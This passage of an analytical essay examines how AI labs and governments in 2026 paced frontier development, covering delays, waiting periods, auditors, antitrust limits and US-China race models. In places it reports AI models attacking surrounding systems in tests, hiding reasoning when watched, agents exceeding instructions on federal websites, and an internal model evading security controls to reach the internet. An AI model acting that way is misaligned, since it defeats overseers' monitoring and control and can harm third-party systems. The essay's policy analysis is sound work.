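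Customers evidently did not leave OpenAI for good during the delay, which counts against the claim that rivals will punish any lab that slows down. An earlier release would still have given OpenAI a few more weeks of sales and a longer lead. OpenAI may also have been lucky in its timing, because Anthropic was having trouble with its own models that quarter.

The delay also helped improve Astra's behavior. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, Astra never tried to do so, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried 56% of the time when run without its normal safeguards. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for the improvement, so the delay probably accounts for only part of it.

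Others doubted that OpenAI should have released the model. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) pointed out in a September 9 letter that OpenAI itself had described Astra as "less monitorable", and that Astra had shown signs of hiding its reasoning when it knew someone was watching. Safety researchers, including some who had helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face attack, warned that changes in how Astra reasons could make a similar investigation harder. In the letter, the senator's office accused OpenAI of appearing to put performance and profit first. The same day, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted the company's view that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd".

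### A second halt

Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. It announced the halt on September 25, hours after saying it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In one, agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the halt to a more alarming incident, in which an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet.

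OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). On October 23 it announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and cutting off internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

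This halt lasted up to four weeks, about twice as long as the one in July, and OpenAI stopped without waiting for a rival to join it. But the company had found a specific fault in its own controls. Continuing to train models that could get past those controls would have risked another public disaster, so even a lab that cared only about profit may well have saved money by stopping.

### Anthropic's November delay

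Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, though no recent accident had prompted it. The aim was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to a passage from Amodei's essay quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

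Anthropic delayed the full internal use of one frontier model, The Straits Times reported. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The delay to internal use probably slowed its research more than the pause in releases did.

Anthropic hasn't begun to train the delayed model, so any commercial loss is months away. It would come when the finished model reaches customers six weeks later than it otherwise would have. Anthropic may make up some of that time by training faster or by improving the models it already has.

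OpenAI responded within hours but did not match the delay. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI's intelligence should exceed people's. They also wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### How much a 14-day wait slows research

The same day, Anthropic adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

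Research doesn't stop during the wait, because Anthropic can carry on with its previous model. The time lost therefore depends on how much faster the new model would have made the work. If the new model would make research twice as fast, then in 14 days Anthropic does half of what it could have done, and needs 7 days with the new model to catch up. In general, the delay is

length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up).

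| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 81 days |

According to The Straits Times, METR, the nonprofit that assesses Anthropic's models, found in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That seems to be the combined effect of all the AI help Anthropic has. The gain from one new model over the previous one is probably much smaller, so the first row may be the most accurate today. If Anthropic would have spent some of the 14 days testing the new model anyway, the wait sets it back even less.

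The table also contains the best argument for the policy. The wait hardly slows a lab whose new models are only a little more useful than the old ones, but it delays the lab by almost its full length when each model greatly speeds up work on the next. Amodei fears this situation, and a lab that already had the rule would not have to invent one in the middle of it. However, 14 days would still give people very little time to understand such a model.

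### Are the steps too small?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, was nearly speechless at the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress stops during each wait. Anthropic's policy would then delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. This is an overestimate, because progress continues during the waits. The total delay would be 42 days if each new model doubled the speed of research, and about 14 days if each made research 1.2 times as fast.

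Häggström had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour. After reading the new essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He wants the driver to stop, and thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

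Amodei calls the measures "first steps" that Anthropic hopes to formalize over time. He describes the 14 days as a "small" step and says Anthropic may extend them. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His disagreement with Häggström is therefore mostly about the size of the danger rather than the number of days. Even 90 days would not be enough if Häggström is right about the danger, but a modest slowdown could be enough if Amodei is right and labs use the time well.

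But the 14-day wait is also well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. Competition could justify part of the difference. If each model doubled a lab's research speed, a lab that waited 90 days while its rivals did not would lose about a month and a half to them with every generation. Competition less clearly justifies waiting 14 days instead of 30, since on the same assumption the lab would lose 15 days per generation instead of 7. Anthropic was willing to delay pre-training by six weeks, so it could presumably have accepted losing another eight days.

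Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind these steps. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and competitors feel they have to match them. He admits this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", and doesn't think spreading them is worth a faster race to superintelligence. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, as Amodei partly concedes. On this view, a 14-day wait can't make up for how much Anthropic speeds up the field by trying to stay in front.

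### Other reasons for slowing down

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) listed the explanations cynics would give for why both labs were holding models back in August. The labs might want to shut out competitors, cut spending before going public, or hide a shortage of computing power. Or they might dislike what they were seeing in their newest models.

A shortage of computing power fits Mythos best. It doesn't explain OpenAI's summer slowdown, because a lab that only wanted to save computing power would not have spent so much of it on monitoring or moved most of Astra's share to other research. A wish to save money before going public doesn't explain Anthropic's November delay, which came 11 days after the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over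 safety concerns*).

Public pressure is a better explanation for OpenAI's halts. Both halts followed embarrassing incidents, and by August members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. But pressure and sincere alarm are hard to separate, since the same incidents caused both. The July pause is some evidence of sincere alarm, because OpenAI was behind Anthropic at the time and had more to lose from waiting.

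Anthropic delayed its next model while Lotz was describing the company as "at the forefront" of development. This fits its policy of promising a delay only when it leads, and a six-week delay is much easier for a leader. No single incident forced the decision, so it looks more voluntary than OpenAI's, but pressure on the whole industry had grown for months and the Democrats had just won Congress.

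None of these explanations fits the decision to withhold Claude in 2022 very well. The public was not yet worried about chatbots, Anthropic was not preparing for a stock market listing, and hardly anyone outside the company knew the model existed. A shortage of computing power may have played some part. The decision is still the clearest example of a lab giving up a commercial opportunity out of caution, and the one in which a rival gained the most.

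Anthropic may face a similar choice in January. If its security work is unfinished and OpenAI has released a better model by then, extending the delay would hurt Anthropic far more than announcing it did.

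## What would make restraint last among rivals?

Anthropic could extend its delay in January much more easily if it knew that OpenAI would not take advantage of the delay. Martin said in September that neither company wanted to slow down without some assurance about the other. Investors were uneasy too, and AI stocks fell in the days after the chief executives endorsed pacing. A lab that slows down needs a way to see whether its rivals are slowing too, and the law has to let the labs agree to slow down.

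### Letting outsiders in

To address mistrust between rivals, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a lab. A team of them would check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models are aligned. They would examine how the lab trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei considers embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

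Amodei wrote that by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In September he had named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress is directly relevant to the pace of AI development.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, but those supervisors have the legal power to demand records and order a bank to change its practices. Anthropic's evaluators have only the access that Anthropic chooses to give them. Even legal powers don't guarantee that anyone acts on a warning. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

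Evaluators with access to a lab's computer logs could quite easily confirm some things about its speed: the day a training run started, how many chips it used, and whether researchers were using a new model before its waiting period ended.

Progress is harder to measure. Anthropic has kept its smaller research projects going during its six-week delay to pre-training. Amodei expects these to make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). An evaluator could confirm that the delay lasted six weeks but would still have to guess whether Anthropic had lost five weeks of progress or two. Estimating how fast the lab would have progressed without its promise would be even harder.

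Rivals also need to know the evaluators' result, since hidden progress makes cheating more tempting. Bank supervision isn't a useful model here because supervisors keep their findings confidential. One bank doesn't need to know whether another is obeying the rules, because the law binds both. Evaluators could protect a lab's secrets by telling its rivals only whether it had kept its promise. That might be enough for a promise with a specific date, but not for a vaguer promise to slow down.

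### Why the labs can't simply agree

Labs that agree with one another to slow down face an antitrust problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, whatever the justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

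Safety may not be much of a defense against an antitrust claim. A society of engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, because the people most at risk from a catastrophe are not the labs' customers and have no say in their contracts. But the labs would still risk years of litigation and triple damages. If customers convinced a court that a joint pause had cost them $1 billion in higher prices, the labs would owe $3 billion.

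The legal risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a lab stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other labs would then be told of the failure and stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract among the labs to stop carries the most legal risk. Labs could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products.

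A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating would all help a pause hold, but they are also evidence against the labs because they help prove that an agreement exists. The safest course under current law is therefore the weakest one, in which each lab publishes its own policy, decides alone when to slow down, and lets outsiders confirm that it did. Labs could probably also agree on how to test models, because a shared test doesn't by itself limit what anyone produces.

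Federal antitrust agencies could reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration among competitors, and Felstead wants them to specify in the new version when courts should weigh a safety pause on its merits. But guidance doesn't bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing.

Encouragement from the White House would not protect the labs either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices. The court held that the companies had no immunity even if federal officials had known about the scheme and tacitly approved of it.

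The cleanest solution is for Congress to require every lab to stop at a certain point. A lab that stopped would then be obeying the law, not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead saw no sign in June that such a law was coming, and also opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI labs, which could become cover for ordinary collusion.

### What the White House Accord requires

The Trump administration chose a voluntary pledge. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection. Each company should

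- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into systems;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord allows for later laws but creates no legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

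The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met the companies and announced some. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

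None of this limits speed. A lab could train its next model as fast as its chips allowed and still comply, provided its controls worked. The Accord could still slow a lab indirectly, because fixing a fault takes time, as OpenAI found in the summer. An auditor who discovered a serious fault might delay a lab by several weeks. But the other labs would carry on in the meantime, and in Gan's model, labs that spend more on safety under the Accord also race harder.

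The Accord may help with pacing mainly by giving outsiders access to the labs. All the leading American labs have now accepted some form of outside check, and inspectors already in a lab to check its controls could later confirm that it was obeying a limit on development speed. Their usefulness would depend on their access, since an auditor who visits once a year would learn much less than an evaluator who is there every day.

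### A legal waiting period

Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days after a lab trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than its predecessors. During that time, nobody could use the model to improve future frontier models. He wrote that American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), so a lab that waited that long alone could soon lose its lead. Amodei made the proposal weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

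An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the wait. A lab has just finished a model that doubles the speed of its research, and each later model will double it again. At the old speed, building the next model would take 120 days. During each wait, the lab keeps working with the older models it is allowed to use.

| | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab finishes second model | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 105 |
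| Third model | Day 90 | Day 150 | Day 165 |
| Fourth model | Day 105 | Day 180 | Day 210 |
| Fifth model | Day 112 | Day 210 | Day 240 |

If the lab uses each new model for research right away, each model takes half as long to build as the one before. By the fourth month, new models arrive every few days, faster than anyone could study them. If the lab waits 60 days before using a model for research, people have at least that long to examine it, and the lab builds its fifth model using its second. The wait puts the lab only 30 days behind at first, but nearly 100 days behind by the fifth model. The gaps between models still shrink with the wait, but later.

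Labs would also lose few sales under the rule, at least at first. As Amodei words it, the limit covers the use of a model for research on its successors, so a lab could sell the model to ordinary customers from the first day. The lab would lose sales later, when its next model arrived late, but every American rival would face the same loss.

A lab could exploit several weak points in the law. It might release a series of small improvements, none of them "significantly" better than the last. It might also argue about what counts as research on future models, since the same engineers use AI to write code for products, safety tests and training runs. An evaluator with access to the logs would help, but someone would still have to decide which work counts. And if the law covered only models that beat every earlier one, a lab in second place could catch up without waiting, which would give the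 leader a strong reason to oppose the law.

### Days, chips or proof

A waiting period is easy to enforce because anyone with access to the logs can count days, and nobody has to decide whether the model is safe. But a fixed wait also ends whether or not researchers have learned anything, so a model that still looked alarming after 90 days could start building its successor the next day.

Limits on computing power are also fairly easy to check. Frontier training depends on huge numbers of chips from a very specialized supply chain, which Carlsmith considers a significant source of leverage. But computing power is only a rough guide to capability. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, after two years a lab under a fixed cap could build a model that would once have required nine times the cap. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap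 to keep capability from rising. A waiting period doesn't need such adjustment, because it applies however a lab improves its model.

A rule based on proof would require a lab to show that its model is safe before going further. Carlsmith argues that labs should have to make a case at least as detailed as those required for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that going ahead without a neutral party's approval should be illegal. Such a rule comes closest to what people want from a slowdown, because the delay lasts as long as the danger does. But nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable AI is safe, so the rule could become an indefinite ban, or the neutral party could come under heavy pressure to accept weak evidence.

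In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a milder draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. These rules differ most when nobody can tell whether a model is safe. A lab that has to prove safety must then stop, but it can probably continue if the government has to prove danger. Under a waiting period, the lab can continue once the period ends.

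Amodei's proposals combine several of these ideas. Besides the wait, labs would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and agencies could block a model whose safety measures hadn't kept up with its capabilities. The combination makes sense. A wait gives testers time to find evidence, which the government might otherwise get only after the model had helped to build the next one. The power to block lets the government act on that evidence, and without that power the wait could become a formality.

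### How much lead is there to spend?

An American law would not bind Chinese labs. Amodei accepts that democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they lead China. Carlsmith calls this kind of slowdown "burning a lead" and warns that the lead may not be large if everyone has been racing to get ahead.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The estimate compares only released models, not those labs were using internally, and it predates the faster progress of that summer.

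A seven-month lead would be enough for a modest slowdown. In the example above, the 90-day wait delayed the fifth model by about four months. If a Chinese lab followed the same path seven months behind and never waited, the American lab would still finish its fifth model about 12 weeks ahead. But the gap would keep shrinking, because the Chinese lab could start using each new model immediately. The United States could follow the rule for several generations of models without losing its lead, but not indefinitely.

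Sacks objects that slowing down gives the lead away. The American Enterprise Institute made the same argument against a halt to work on superintelligence, saying that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

This is a good argument against a long halt by one country, but a weaker one against a wait of a few months that leaves the United States in front. A lead is useful mainly for deploying AI first or for making the next model safer before anyone else can build one. Sacks is right that the time is wasted if the extra safety isn't needed, but if it is, a United States that doesn't use its lead to work on safety will reach the danger seven months before China does.

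Sacks's objection is strongest if China can speed up while the United States waits. A Chinese lab might steal a model's weights, or buy access to an American model and use it for research on days when its maker could not. Security and sales restrictions therefore matter more under a speed limit than without one. Amodei similarly wants to keep export controls on chips because a longer lead leaves more room to slow down. But the controls may make China less willing to cooperate, and cooperation is the only way to slow down for longer than the lead lasts.

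### When countries might stop out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) argues that two countries might both halt work on superintelligence for purely selfish reasons. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a halt, but the argument rests on a simple model that anyone can check.

Each country either races or pauses. If a country that races wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both countries. A country that pauses takes every precaution and avoids this risk, but it can still win. Winning safely is worth 1, and the loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything.

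Suppose the two countries are evenly matched and a safe victory is worth 1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, but its victory carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good, racing yields 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, so the country races. If a catastrophe is three times as bad, racing yields only 0.33, and the country is better off pausing as long as its rival pauses too.

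A country with a large lead behaves differently. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these results when luck plays a small part in the race:

| Cost of a catastrophe (a safe win is worth 1) | Evenly matched countries | One country has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
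| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

(The 88% is the leader's chance if both countries make the same choice.)

Sacks's fear matches the cases where the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader is so likely to win that taking risks gains it little, while the follower has hardly any chance unless it takes them. But if both governments think a catastrophe would be much worse than defeat, a lead helps restraint. When they put the harm from a catastrophe between 3.6 and 8.9, two evenly matched countries will each pause only if they trust the other to, while a clear leader will pause anyway and the follower does best to pause too.

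Pausing becomes more attractive when the race is harder to predict or when second place is worth something. If luck matters twice as much, evenly matched countries both pause once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 2.2.

The model assumes that a pause removes all danger, which makes pausing look better than it probably is. It also has only two countries, which choose once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real governments choose repeatedly, may disagree about the danger, and have elections to win. Their model leaves out a milder option between racing and stopping, which is what Amodei proposes.

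In the model, restraint depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain that year. This evidence is mostly old and Western. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests he does not think a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good. The researchers concede that competition still dominates.

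Carlsmith reaches a similar view with different numbers. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if only your country rushes, 60% if only its rival does, and 10% if neither does. You would rush if you expected your rival to, but if your rival held back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the chance of extinction. As with the labs, each side's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so declaring that China is bound to cheat makes cheating more likely. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race anyway.

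### What the United States and China have done

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, including its biological, nuclear and cyber risks. When Xi came to Washington in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this in a footnote to his November essay.

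A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, say, an American lab's runaway agents broke into Chinese systems and Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack. But a hotline doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

Anthropic has suggested a more ambitious precedent, the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, the company said any pause would need the leading labs to take part and to have a credible way to show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down, and said Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

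The 1987 missile treaty worked for many years because inspectors could count missiles and watch the two sides destroy them. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Inspectors would have less to count with AI, though they could find a large data center in satellite pictures and perhaps confirm that a big training run had not started. A 90-day wait would be much harder to check in another country, because it depends on what researchers do with a model they already have. Inspectors would need the kind of access to Chinese labs that Anthropic has only just begun to give outsiders at home.
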